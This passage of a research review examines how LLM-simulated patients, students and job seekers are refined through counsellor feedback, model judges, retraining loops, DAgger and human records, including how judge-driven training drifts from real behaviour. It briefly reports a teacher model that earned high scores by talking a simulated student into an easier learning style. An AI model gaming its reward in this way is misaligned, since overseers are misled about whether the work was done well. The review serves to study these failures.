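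Crowd raters are easier to recruit in large numbers than experts. They can spot a contradiction or a nonsensical reply, but most have no special knowledge of how depression, for example, affects conversation. Taillandier and colleagues consider crowds useful for broad assessments of realism and diversity, and suggest that a structured procedure may help experts agree. They also warn that fluent, assertive language can lead human evaluators to overrate what they read.

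### Turning counsellors' comments into principles

*Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) lets counsellors improve a simulated patient without writing prompts. The counsellor chats with a patient played by GPT-4 and can praise, criticise or rewrite any reply. A language model turns this feedback into a general principle and adds it to the patient's instructions. For example, if the counsellor objects that the patient cheers up at the first kind word, the principle might be to respond to encouragement with self-doubt. The counsellor can edit the principle, then rewind the conversation and see whether the new reply is better.

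A pilot with six counsellors revealed two problems. The counsellors had met so many different patients that they found it hard to say what was realistic, so the researchers asked later participants to recreate one difficult case from memory. GPT-4 also often failed to do what the principles required. Of 276 replies, 55 (20 percent) were unsatisfactory. Some neglected part of a complicated principle or applied it in the wrong situation, and others were awkward, such as a patient saying "Hi" in the middle of a conversation.

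Louie and colleagues therefore added a check before each reply:

1. The model splits every principle into yes-or-no questions. "Use short sentences and avoid clinical terms" becomes two questions.
2. It adds questions about ordinary conversation, such as whether the reply answers what the counsellor asked.
3. It marks the questions that don't apply at this point and answers the rest.
4. If any answer is no, it rewrites the reply.

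The model still evaluates itself, but most of the criteria come from a person. The researchers tested the check on 40 replies with known errors. Counsellors preferred the checked version in 30 percent of cases and the unchecked one in 15 percent, and had no preference in the rest. The share of awkward replies fell from 15 to 2.5 percent. For 50 randomly chosen replies, most of which needed no correction, counsellors preferred the checked version in 18 percent of comparisons and the unchecked one in 4 percent.

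In the main study, 25 counsellors each wrote a scenario and talked to the resulting patient for 10 minutes. They then spent 30 minutes with the same patient while adding principles. They produced 123 principles, a median of five per patient. Afterwards, five of the counsellors rated all 25 pairs of transcripts without being told which version had principles. All ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Creators: scenario only | Creators: change with principles | Outside judges: scenario only | Outside judges: change with principles |
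|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 5.24 | +0.80 | 5.32 | +0.31 |
| Resembles the past case (creators) or a typical case (judges) | 4.80 | +0.76 | 4.91 | +0.49 |
| Mirrors the case's challenges (creators) or challenges the counsellor (judges) | 4.52 | +1.00 | 2.13 | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Stays in role | 6.32 | +0.08 (not significant) | 6.29 | +0.09 (not significant) |

The creators knew which simulated patient had been given their principles, had spent half an hour improving it, and always met it second. The outside judges' ratings are therefore better evidence, and they show less than half the gain in authenticity that the creators reported. The judges also found neither version very challenging, although the aim was to recreate difficult cases.

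The judges agreed only slightly on which patient was better. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.05 and 0.23. One judge found a patient guided by principles formulaic and robotic, while its creator thought it talked like an actual person. Real transcripts might have settled such disputes, but privacy rules make them hard to obtain, and the study used none.

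The principles often conflicted. Counsellors told 14 simulated patients to be concise and 9 to be less self-aware and more disorganised. They told 12 to ask for advice and 3 not to look for solutions. All of these could be right, because patients differ, and a developer who applied the most common principles to every simulated patient would lose those differences.

### Later simulated patients

*CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied this method on a larger scale. The team built 500 simulated clients from published reports of real counselling cases. Ten psychologists talked to the clients and wrote principles for them, and two psychologists had to approve each client. In a test on 50 clients, two professionals rated authenticity at 5.85 out of 7 without principles and 6.25 with them. The rating for challenging the counsellor rose from 3.83 to 4.08. These gains are close to those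 reported by Louie and colleagues' outside judges, and both sets of ratings measure plausibility to experts.

*Eeyore* (2025) involves experts in selecting training data, refining patient profiles and training the model on preferences. Fifteen experts took part in the evaluation, but it did not test how much each kind of involvement contributed, because human evaluation was too expensive and automatic evaluation was not sensitive enough.

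Expert feedback has not stopped simulated patients across the field from recovering too quickly. *PatientAct* (Sabour, NG and colleagues, 2026) reports that current simulated clients still disclose too readily, accept new interpretations without resistance, and resolve their main problem in one session.

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing simulated depressed patients, produced with seven models and two methods, one of them Roleplay-doh, with 1,398 conversations between people. A language model classified each message by stage, from being stuck in a problem, through reflection, to change. More than 40 percent of the human patients were still at the problem stage throughout the first 16 turns, while the simulated patients quickly moved on from about the third turn.

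Human messages averaged 18 words. Messages generated with Roleplay-doh averaged 82 to 319 words, depending on the model, even though brevity was one of the most common requests from Louie and colleagues' counsellors. Hoang and colleagues ran a reimplementation on ready-made profiles rather than on the patients the counsellors had refined, so this result doesn't show that the counsellors' feedback failed. Their comparison is also imperfect because the human conversations were acted or came from crowdworkers, and a language model played the counsellor in the simulations.

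### What teachers noticed about simulated students

Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, studied 2,861 tutoring conversations between teachers and simulated sixth-graders. GPT-3.5 played the pupils, each of whom believed in a wrong solution to a maths problem. The researchers also interviewed 12 of the teachers for an hour each about how these pupils differed from real ones. The teachers described several artefacts:

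- The language was too complex and too long, with too many formulas.
- The pupils rarely showed frustration, fear or embarrassment.
- They kept trying, whereas real pupils often give up or go quiet.
- They asked no questions to help their own understanding.
- They sometimes abandoned their solution as soon as the teacher objected.

A list like this gives developers specific problems to fix. Martynova and colleagues suggested adjustable levels of engagement, occasional spelling mistakes and an extra prompt that shortens each reply, but did not test these changes. *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026) describes similar complaints from 15 trainee teachers who tutored a simulated fifth-grader in late 2025. They said he was "talking too much" and "being too smart". The simulated student's developers then used such complaints to look for inauthentic replies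 and improve them.

The interviews also help show which apparent faults are realistic. Two thirds of the teachers said simulated pupils sometimes lost track of the conversation, but just as many said real pupils do the same. A judge that scores consistency would penalise this behaviour. Simulated pupils who kept returning to the same wrong solution frustrated several teachers. Most of those interviewed recognised this as common, though, and Martynova and colleagues recommend keeping it.

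Scores from the same project were much less informative. Teachers rated 79 percent of the conversations as typical of a sixth-grader. These ratings gave little sign that the simulated pupils did far more of the talking than real students. They produced 68 percent of all the words, compared with 12 to 34 percent for students in recorded human lessons and tutoring. Some of this gap may come from the setting, since the human data included whole-class maths lessons and language tutoring.

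The ratings may partly reflect how well the lesson went. Teachers resolved the pupil's confusion in 83 percent of the conversations they called typical and 43 percent of the others. A developer who rewarded a model for "typical" conversations might therefore get simulated pupils who learn unusually easily.

### A review budget

An invented example shows how far a reviewer's time goes. A simulation with 1,000 agents and 100 steps produces 100,000 actions. Reviewing a random 1 percent at one minute each takes 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. If 50 of those 1,000 actions are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of

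1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

The true rate is therefore probably between 3.6 and 6.4 percent, assuming the sampled actions are independent. If errors cluster in a few agents or steps, the calculation needs to account for that.

Seventeen hours of review is reasonable for this measurement, but correcting actions one by one is impractical. The run contains about 5,000 wrong actions, of which the reviewer has found 50. Corrections made after the run also come too late for the steps that built on the mistakes. Correcting them in time would mean pausing the simulation for ten minutes at every step while the reviewer read ten actions. Human feedback on a simulation of this size therefore has to change actions that nobody reads, through general rules or retraining.

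The choice of steps matters as much as the number of actions. Suppose the error rate rises steadily from 1 percent at the first step to 9 percent at the last. The same 1,000 reviews would typically give these results:

| Actions reviewed | Estimated error rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the first ten steps | 1.4% | 0.6–2.1% |
| 1,000 from the whole run | 5.0% | 3.6–6.4% |
| 500 from the first ten steps | 1.4% | 0.3–2.4% |
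| 500 from the last ten steps | 8.6% | 6.2–11.1% |

Reviewing only the early steps of a run gives a precise but very misleading estimate of the simulation's faithfulness. A random sample of the whole run gives an accurate average, but the trend is visible only if the reviewer sorts the results by step. Splitting the reviews between the beginning and the end makes the drift obvious.

One minute per action is also optimistic for late steps, because the reviewer may need to know what the agent did earlier. Going to lunch looks normal unless the reviewer knows it is the agent's third lunch that day. Reviewers could catch this by reading the complete runs of ten agents, which is also 1,000 actions, but they would learn little about the other 990 agents.

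### What reviewers cannot see

Even careful reviewers usually can't tell when a simulated population does something too often, though they can spot a single odd action. For example, Chen and colleagues' simulated video users liked and shared videos far more than real users did. Each like is believable on its own, so a reviewer would have no reason to reject it. Reviewing more actions would not help much, because few people know how often real users like a video.

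The natural remedy is to show reviewers how often real people do the things they are judging. A teacher who knows that real students usually supply at most a third of the words in a conversation can see that a simulated student who supplies two thirds is unusual, and can suggest why.

Hoang and colleagues did something similar with examples instead of frequencies. They gave 20 mental health professionals a patient profile, a human conversation for that profile and excerpts from two simulated ones, and asked which simulation was more realistic. The majority's choice matched the benchmark's ranking about 92 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose pairs at least four places apart in a ranking of 14. Nobody judged without the human example, so the study doesn't show how much the example helped. The professionals also saw only the first three patient messages, which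 is too few to judge drift.

Once reviewers have used frequencies from a set of human records to write corrections, a fair test needs different records. A program can also compare frequencies without a reviewer. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) proposes rerunning published experiments with agents and using a fixed statistical procedure to check whether the agents reproduce the human effect. Reviewers are probably more useful for explaining a gap between agents and humans and deciding whether it matters.

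Reviewers need to avoid overcorrecting. Those who see that simulated patients trust counsellors too readily might write a rule that makes every patient suspicious. The average level of trust could then match the human records while the trusting patients disappear. It would be better to apply the rule to only some patients, in a proportion taken from the records.

### Evidence from long runs

No published test seems to have had people correct a simulation over a long run and then compared the result with records of real behaviour. The study with the eight software engineers comes closest. After training on the engineers' choices, agents took part in ten new social events, each lasting three simulated days. The researchers divided the agents' time into six categories and compared it with a human reference. For one model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence fell from 0.610 to 0.084. Time spent coordinating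 the event rose from 8 to 36 percent, and idle or off-task time fell from 31 to 22 percent.

However, the "human reference" consisted of other simulated runs, in which annotators steered the agents through the same interface. In the training data, about 96 percent of the accepted decisions were GPT-4o's suggestions. If the annotators worked the same way in the reference runs, a model generated most of the supposedly human behaviour.

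The instructions also pushed the agents to act more competently than real people, because annotators had to prefer actions that were feasible, well timed and helpful to the agent's goal. Real guests forget invitations and arrive late. Because the comparison uses total time over three days, it cannot show whether the agents were further from the reference on the third day than on the first.

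## Retraining the model on scored or rewritten simulation output

When a reviewer corrects one agent's action, the other agents' behavior doesn't change. Retraining can spread the correction to actions that nobody reads, because it changes the model that plays all the agents. It spreads a judge's mistakes in the same way, so the choice of judge matters even more for retraining than for a reminder that lasts one reply.

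### The loop in GenSim

GenSim, a platform that Tang and colleagues released in 2024 and published the following year, can retrain its agents' model between rounds of a simulation. Tang and colleagues added this loop because unexpected results early in a run can accumulate and grow. It has four steps:

1. The agents act for a round, and the platform records each prompt q together with the action a that the model produced.
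2. GPT-4o or a person evaluates the pair, by giving it a score s or by writing a better action a′. A pair need not have both.
3. The training program uses (q, a, s) for reinforcement learning and (q, a′) for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The retrained model plays the agents in the next round.

In an invented example from a job market, q describes Dana, a bookkeeper who has been out of work for two months and has just received an offer that pays more than her last job. The model answers that Dana turns it down and waits for something better. The judge might give this answer 2 points out of 5, or rewrite it so that Dana accepts.

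Tang and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for reinforcement learning. This widely used method compares each action's score with an estimate of the typical score in that situation, and limits how much a single update can change the model.

The loop was tested on a simulated job market in which LLaMA3-8B, a small open model, played the agents. GPT-4o supplied all the feedback and also produced the test results, by rating the "reasonableness" of the agents' actions from 1 to 5. In a single round, training on scored output and training on rewritten output both raised the ratings, whatever the number of labelled examples, and rewriting raised them more. Over several rounds, the ratings were unsatisfactory without correction, while the retrained models' gains grew from round to round.

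The experiment shows that the training works in the technical sense that a small model can learn what GPT-4o rates as reasonable and carry what it has learned into the next round of the simulation.

### When the teacher is also the examiner

Whether the agents also became more like real job seekers is a separate question, which these ratings can't answer. To see why, suppose that 70 percent of real people in Dana's position accept the offer, and that the judge gives 5 points for accepting and 2 for refusing. Before any training, 60 percent of the agents accept. In each round, the program collects many actions, keeps them in proportion to their scores, and retrains the model until it reproduces the mix that was kept. If the share of acceptances was p, it becomes

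5p / (5p + 2(1 − p))

| | Share who accept | Average score | Distance from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents before training | 60% | 3.80 | 10 points |
| After round 1 | 79% | 4.37 | 9 points |
| After round 2 | 90% | 4.71 | 20 points |
| After round 3 | 96% | 4.88 | 26 points |
| Real people | 70% | 4.10 | – |

The judge's score improves with each round of training, but the agents' distance from real people shrinks a little in the first round and then nearly triples. Real people would score only 4.10 with this judge, lower than the agents score after one round.

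Rewriting would be even faster. If the judge turned every refusal into an acceptance, a model that copied the rewrites perfectly would score 5 after one round. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewriting did better in their test because a revised action contains more information than a score. That is probably right, but some of that information is the judge's preferences, and the same judge then scored the result. Gains that grow over several rounds are also ambiguous, because more training on GPT-4o's preferences should raise GPT-4o's ratings whether the agents are getting closer to human behaviour or overshooting it.

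Tang and colleagues acknowledge that using a model as the judge may bias the assessment, and that they did not check GPT-4o's scores against expert ratings because human annotation was too expensive. They also did not examine how a model's biases affect the errors it finds and the corrections it makes, especially in ethical dilemmas or conflicts between groups.

The same paper does use records of real people, but to argue for simulations with many agents. Tang and colleagues had agents rate films for users in a data set of 32 million real ratings, repeated this ten times with samples of different sizes, and measured how much the simulated ratings fluctuated between repetitions. Comparing simulated and real ratings before and after retraining would have tested whether retraining improved fidelity, at least for film ratings.

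An earlier experiment gives some idea of how large the examiner's error can be. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the small model Mistral 7B to pursue goals in social situations such as negotiations. The model learned first from conversations between two copies of GPT-4, then from its own conversations. In both cases, GPT-4 selected the conversations in which an agent came close to its goal. GPT-4 and human annotators then rated goal completion on 14 hard tasks from 0 to 10.

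| Agent | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 rated the trained small model nearly as high as itself, but human raters scored the model almost a full point below GPT-4. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and the human ratings widened as training went on. GPT-4's overrating of the trained model can't simply be a preference for its own text, because it overrated its own conversations by less.

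The training did help, since people also rated the trained model 2.05 points more believable than the original Mistral. But even the human ratings in this experiment don't measure fidelity, because real people often negotiate badly and an agent that always reaches its goal would be a poor stand-in for them.

### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a result about such loops in a simple case where a quantity y depends on features x through unknown coefficients θ*, plus noise. In a job market, x might describe a job's pay and commute, and y a person's willingness to take it. The model first estimates θ* from real data. It then generates examples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model re-estimates θ* from only the accepted examples.

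The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts an example if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where r sets how strict it is and σ_c allows for noise. The filter can help at first. It removes examples that are far off, so the estimates vary less, and this can outweigh the bias that the filter introduces. After many rounds, however, the model's estimate converges to θ_c. If the verifier is wrong about people, the model ends up wrong by the same amount, ‖θ* − θ_c‖. Changing the strictness affects how fast the model gets there, but not where it ends up.

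Yi and colleagues also saw early gains level off or reverse in experiments with generated images of digits and with a small language model that summarised news. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to GenSim, because a job market is much more complicated than a linear equation. But it suggests that some of GenSim's early improvement may well have been real, since GPT-4o probably knew things about job seekers that an 8-billion-parameter model did not. Only a comparison with human records could show when the real improvement stopped.

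Filtering the output with a correct verifier avoids the problem. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained models on arithmetic problems that another model had solved. A model trained on an unfiltered set 50 times as large as the original training data did worse than the model that had generated the answers. When a perfect verifier selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. Arithmetic has right answers to check against, but for Dana's decision the nearest equivalent is the share of people in her position who accept.

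### Four roles in YuLan-OneSim

YuLan-OneSim, a 2025 platform that Wang and colleagues built with several of GenSim's developers, divides a similar loop into four roles:

- The verifier scores the model's reply r to a prompt p according to predefined criteria.
- The reasoner explains the score s.
- If the score is below a threshold, the refiner uses the prompt, the reply, the score and the explanation to write a corrected reply r′.
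- The tuner retrains the model, with supervised fine-tuning on (p, r′) or reinforcement learning on (p, r, s, r′).

A language model or a person can fill any of the first three roles. The explanation, the main addition to GenSim's design, should help the refiner fix the actual fault, much as specific instructions worked better than general reminders in the conversations Leins and colleagues studied. The threshold saves work, but it also determines which behaviour disappears. If the verifier considers refusing a good offer unreasonable, the refiner will rewrite the refusals and leave the acceptances unchanged.

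Wang and colleagues write that retraining on feedback significantly improves the simulation, but they don't test this. Their experiments examine how good the automatically written simulation code is, whether the simulations are reliable, how fast they run, and how well an automated researcher designs studies and writes reports. None compares runs with and without this retraining. A worked example in the appendix shows how users can select replies, have a model score or improve them, and export the result as a data set, but it doesn't measure what a model learns from that data.

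The reliability experiments would have suited such a comparison. In one, 100 agents on a grid adopted cultural traits from their neighbours and became more like them, while distinct regions survived, as a theory by the political scientist Robert Axelrod predicts. In the other, agents simulated a year of the Brazilian housing market, and Wang and colleagues compared the resulting prices with real ones from 2020. The simulation reproduced the main peaks but had too few homes in the middle of the price range. Running it again after retraining would have shown whether the loop corrected that shortfall.

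Wang and colleagues rely on feedback because privacy rules, ethical constraints and limited access often make real social data hard to obtain. This is a good reason not to require such data for training, but it is less convincing for testing, which needs far fewer records. The housing experiment also shows that suitable records sometimes exist.

### Training agents to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues trained agents for consistency rather than reasonableness. They were motivated partly by an earlier project in which a model learned to teach a simulated student. The teacher could easily talk the student into a learning style that was easier to teach, and so earn high scores without teaching well.

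Llama 3.1 8B was trained for three roles: a student, a patient and a chat partner. For each role, training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 39,000 lines of dialogue produced by three models. The model then generated its own conversations, and Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each line fitted the persona. This judgement, the prompt-to-line consistency described earlier, was the reward for further training with PPO.

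In new conversations, the share of consistent lines rose from 0.62 to 0.98 for the chat partner (a relative increase of 58.5%), from 0.82 to 0.99 for the student (20.6%) and from 0.66 to 0.90 for the patient (37.6%). The next table shows the scores by conversation length.

| Role | Training | 10 turns | 20 turns | 40 turns | 60 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | none | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
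| Student | supervised only | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Student | with PPO | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Patient | none | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Patient | supervised only | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Patient | with PPO | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chat partner | none | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Chat partner | supervised only | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Chat partner | with PPO | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

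PPO made the biggest difference for the patient, the role in which untrained models lose their persona most clearly. Supervised fine-tuning alone made the patient worse, as did Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from existing lines labelled as good or bad. With this third method, the patient's score fell from 0.58 in the shortest conversations to 0.17 in the longest. For the chat partner, supervised fine-tuning had already produced nearly all the improvement.

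Even with PPO, the patient's consistency score fell from 0.95 in shorter conversations to 0.88 in longer ones. Each score seems to be based on only about ten conversations, so the decline could be chance. The scores also average over whole conversations, which would hide part of any drift towards the end.

The judge that gave the rewards also produced these scores. Abdulhai and colleagues did have people rate 30 lines from the trained models, and report that the ratings support the improvement. A different model, GPT-4o mini, rated ten conversations per role on other qualities. The patient got 80 percent for keeping to its goals but only 40 percent for adaptivity, while the student and the chat partner got over 70 percent for adaptivity. Without ratings of the untrained patient, it is unclear whether training made the patient rigid.

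One of the project's sample conversations shows how this might happen. Henry, a construction manager, finds it hard to express emotion and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. He begins by dismissing "therapy-nonsense". The therapist keeps gently asking what he is afraid of, and in his fifth reply Henry admits he fears people will find out he is "not as put together" as he pretends. The judge marked this line as inconsistent because such vulnerability doesn't fit his persona.

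A therapist would probably call Henry's line progress. If it had come up in training, it would have earned no reward, and the model would have learned to keep Henry closed off. This seems to be the kind of justified change that Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge their approach may penalise.

### Labels for the situations that agents reach themselves

The patient's results may also reflect the compounding errors described earlier. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on conversations that several models had already had, while PPO trained it on conversations it was having itself, including ones that had started to go wrong. Compounding errors can't be the whole explanation, because many of the patient lines that the model copied were already inconsistent.

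Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm for this problem in 2011, called dataset aggregation or DAgger:

1. An expert performs the task, and the program trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The program performs the task itself, makes mistakes and gets into situations that the expert never reached.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken there.
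4. The training program adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new version on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the researchers keep the version that does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2. This helps early on, when a weak program would otherwise often end up in situations that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, one of the versions satisfies

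J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1)

Here ε is the lowest average error a single policy could have achieved over all the situations collected, and u is again the most that one mistake can add to the cost of the rest of the run. O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on the run's length, T. As with the earlier bound, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T as long as mistakes can be undone. The proof also assumes unlimited data in every round and a mathematically convenient loss function, and a language model has neither.

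Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, describe several training methods with one formula, which makes them easier to compare. Leaving out an optional term that limits the size of the change, all of them maximise

E[w(q, a) log π(a | q)]

where π(a | q) is the probability that the model gives to action a in situation q, and w is the weight of the example. The methods differ in where the situations come from, where the actions come from, and how the examples are weighted. GenSim's rewriting, which Li and colleagues don't discuss, fits the same scheme.

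| Method | Situations | Actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | the expert's | the expert's | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | the learner's | the learner's | how far the score exceeds the typical score |
| Dataset aggregation | increasingly the learner's | the expert's | 1 |
| GenSim's rewriting | the learner's | GPT-4o's or a person's | 1 |

If the labels from earlier rounds stay in the training data, GenSim's rewriting is close to dataset aggregation. This is a strength, because the model gets corrections for situations that its own errors led to. But dataset aggregation's guarantee is relative to the expert, which here is GPT-4o, so even perfect training would only produce agents whose behavior matches GPT-4o's corrections.

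Putting a person in that position is difficult. An expert driver can look at any point on the track and decide how to steer. The expert on Dana is the real bookkeeper she represents, and records of the bookkeeper's behavior don't cover situations that only the agent got into. Researchers could describe such a situation to the bookkeeper and ask what she would do. Her answer would be valuable, but it would be a prediction of her own behavior rather than a record of it. A researcher who rewrites Dana's action knows even less about what the bookkeeper would do.

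Researchers have recently tested the idea in programming, where a larger model can serve as the expert and automated tests can check the result. Li and colleagues trained small models to fix bugs in real software. At each turn, either the small model (the student) or the larger one (the teacher) acted. The teacher acted less often over time but labelled every turn. Their 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 23.4 percent after ordinary imitation and 26.2 percent with the best competing method.

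The more relevant measure for simulation is how far the student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached itself. For a 4-billion-parameter student trained with ordinary imitation, this divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, whereas with dataset aggregation it stayed near 0.10. An equivalent measurement for simulated people would compare agents with humans in situations the agents had created.

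Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, used a simpler version. The student starts a task, the expert takes over at a random point and finishes it, and the student trains only on the expert's part of the successful attempts. A small student trained this way solved 14 percent more tasks than with ordinary imitation, and a larger one solved 13 percent more.

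Lauffer and colleagues also found that training a model on its own successful attempts can make it considerably worse. In some attempts, the model passed every test but spent much of the time rereading the same files, and training reinforced the habit. They had to discard attempts that contained the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. A judge that looks only at how a simulated conversation ends could approve conversations with similar faults, and there would be no software test to filter them first.

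### Loss of variety

Training on a model's own output also tends to make the output less varied. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that rare kinds of output disappear when each generation of a model trains indiscriminately on text from the one before. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains this with a die. If someone rolls a die ten times without getting a 2, then reweights the die to match those rolls, it can never land on 2 again.

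Retraining a model on its own simulation output can remove rare behaviour. If 1 percent of agents refuse every job offer, a random sample of 100 actions contains no such refusal 37 percent of the time. If each round of retraining makes the model exactly reproduce the frequencies in a sample of N of its own actions, the chance that two random agents behave differently is multiplied by 1 − 1/N per round on average. This measure of variety halves after about 69 rounds with 100 actions per round, and after nearly 7,000 rounds with 10,000.

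Chance alone therefore changes agents' behaviour slowly in a large simulation, but selection by a judge changes it quickly. In the job-market example, the share of agents who refuse falls from 40 to 4 percent in three rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a general version of this result. If a model retrains only on its own output and a reward determines which output is kept, the expected reward rises to its maximum and the variation in reward vanishes. Generation settings can add to the effect. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that settings which favour the most likely responses remove rare ones before any training.

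The usual reply is that the danger comes from discarding real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models don't collapse if generated data are added to the original real data instead of replacing them. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can still be worse than one trained on real data alone, because the generated share keeps growing. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists even with mixed data, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data.

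Real data also can't fully offset a judge that keeps selecting in one direction. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes mixing real data with selected output as a remedy that doesn't restore all the variety. In the job-market example, suppose half the training data in every round are records of real people, 70 percent of whom accept, and the other half are actions the judge has selected. The agents' acceptance rate then settles at about 81 percent, which is much better than nearly 100 but still 11 points too high. Without the selection, it would settle at 70 percent.

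Some of the alarming results may overstate how fast variety disappears. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced much of the rapid loss in one common set-up to software that reused the same random numbers in every generation. When they varied these numbers, two models that had quickly become repetitive kept almost all their variety of phrasing through three generations. Models still drifted slowly without the reuse, and three of the five they followed became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high. A developer who retrains agents repeatedly should therefore measure variety against people, for example with the coverage measure described earlier, which does not count behaviour unlike anything in the human records.

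Neither GenSim nor YuLan-OneSim compares how varied the agents are before and after retraining. Abdulhai and colleagues' results suggest a possible trade-off between diversity and consistency. Among the untrained models, Llama's conversations were much more diverse than Mistral's but less consistent. An agent that says little beyond its persona has few opportunities to contradict it, so rewarding consistency could favour agents that say less.

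## Retraining the model on records of human behaviour

Training on logs and transcripts of real people avoids the main weakness of a model judge, because these records show what people did rather than what a judge considers reasonable. But such records are scarce and cover only the situations that real people got into. They also usually show only one choice in each situation, when the same person might have made several others.

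### Simulated students who plan a stretch at a time

Radmehr and colleagues ran one of the most thorough tests against held-out records. Their system, ALPS ("Align Long-term by Planning Short-term"), simulates students in two learning environments. In one, a physics game, students work out what decides a tug-of-war between teams of small, medium and large characters. They can experiment with different teams or predict the results of eight contests, and a wrong prediction sends them back to the experiments. In the other, a pharmacy simulation, a mother reports a breastfeeding problem. The student questions her and the baby, looks things up, and can ask a pharmacist for hints.

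As with the 249 students in the physics game, the researchers used the logs of 140 pharmacy students for development and kept the other 94 for the test. They sorted the students into six behaviour profiles for the game and five for the pharmacy. For example, a "thorough learner" experiments often and systematically, while a "stubborn grinder" hardly experiments and keeps guessing. Some pharmacy students never question the baby, and others never question the mother. Such profiles are much easier to check against a log than a description like "curious".

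A simple simulated student reads its profile and the current state, then picks one action at a time. ALPS splits the work:

1. A planner reads the profile and a summary of the session so far, then sets targets for the next stretch. In the physics game, a stretch is a round of experiments and the predictions that follow, up to the first wrong one. A plan might call for eight experiments, two of them informative, and five predictions, the last one wrong.
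2. An action generator picks individual actions to carry out the plan.
3. The program summarises what happened, which may differ from the plan, and the planner starts on the next stretch.

The median session in the physics game has 41 actions but only five stretches, so the planner has to stick to the profile over only about five decisions, which gives errors fewer chances to compound.

### What real sessions added

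The researchers adapted a small model, Qwen3-8B, in four ways: putting three real sessions in the prompt, reward-ranked fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on the real logs, and supervised fine-tuning followed by reward-ranked fine-tuning. For supervised training, they cut each real session into stretches. Each stretch became a training example for the planner, with a plan worked out from what the student did, and each action became a training example for the generator. They trained a separate set of additional weights for every profile, in some cases on data from only eight students.

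The table gives density, coverage and the share of sessions that passed the judge's test, in that order. All figures are percentages.

| Adaptation | Pharmacy, one action at a time | Pharmacy, with planning | Physics, one action at a time | Physics, with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 37 / 4 / 47 | 31 / 8 / 42 | 48 / 69 / 7 | 16 / 14 / 15 |
| Reward-ranked only | 21 / 14 / 28 | 37 / 7 / 68 | 6 / 5 / 5 | 35 / 8 / 26 |
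| Supervised | 38 / 43 / 53 | 65 / 51 / 73 | 29 / 11 / 19 | 46 / 48 / 48 |
| Supervised, then reward-ranked | 29 / 27 / 44 | 70 / 58 / 76 | 32 / 11 / 24 | 53 / 46 / 41 |

With planning, supervised training on real sessions raised coverage from 8.3 to 51.0 percent in the pharmacy and from 13.5 to 47.7 percent in the physics game, so the simulated students resembled about half of the held-out students, up from about a tenth. In the physics game, the same logs helped a model that chose one action at a time much less. Its coverage fell from 69 to 11 percent, although its sessions before training were the mechanical ones described earlier.

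Radmehr and colleagues also replaced each trained part with its untrained version. Without the trained planner, density and coverage in the pharmacy fell back to their levels before training. Without the trained generator, coverage fell most. The planner therefore seems to have learned how each type of student behaves overall, and the generator how students of the same type differ.

In the physics game, density and coverage improved for every profile except the stubborn grinder, for whom both got worse. The researchers point out that this student is defined mostly by what they don't do, so the planner has to leave out experiments in one stretch after another. This is unfortunate, because a tutoring system might be designed to help students who guess instead of experimenting.

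It is also unclear whether training reduced drift. The analysis of increasingly long opening portions of sessions, described earlier, covered only the larger GPT-OSS-120B without retraining. The results for the retrained models cover whole sessions, so they could reflect improvement early in the session, late in it or both.

### Why filtering the model's own sessions helped so little

Used alone, reward-ranked fine-tuning achieved 7.4 percent coverage in the pharmacy and 7.5 percent in the physics game, slightly below prompting. Used after supervised training, it did not significantly improve any measure. In the physics game, coverage for the profile with the lowest coverage fell from 16.8 to 5.0 percent.

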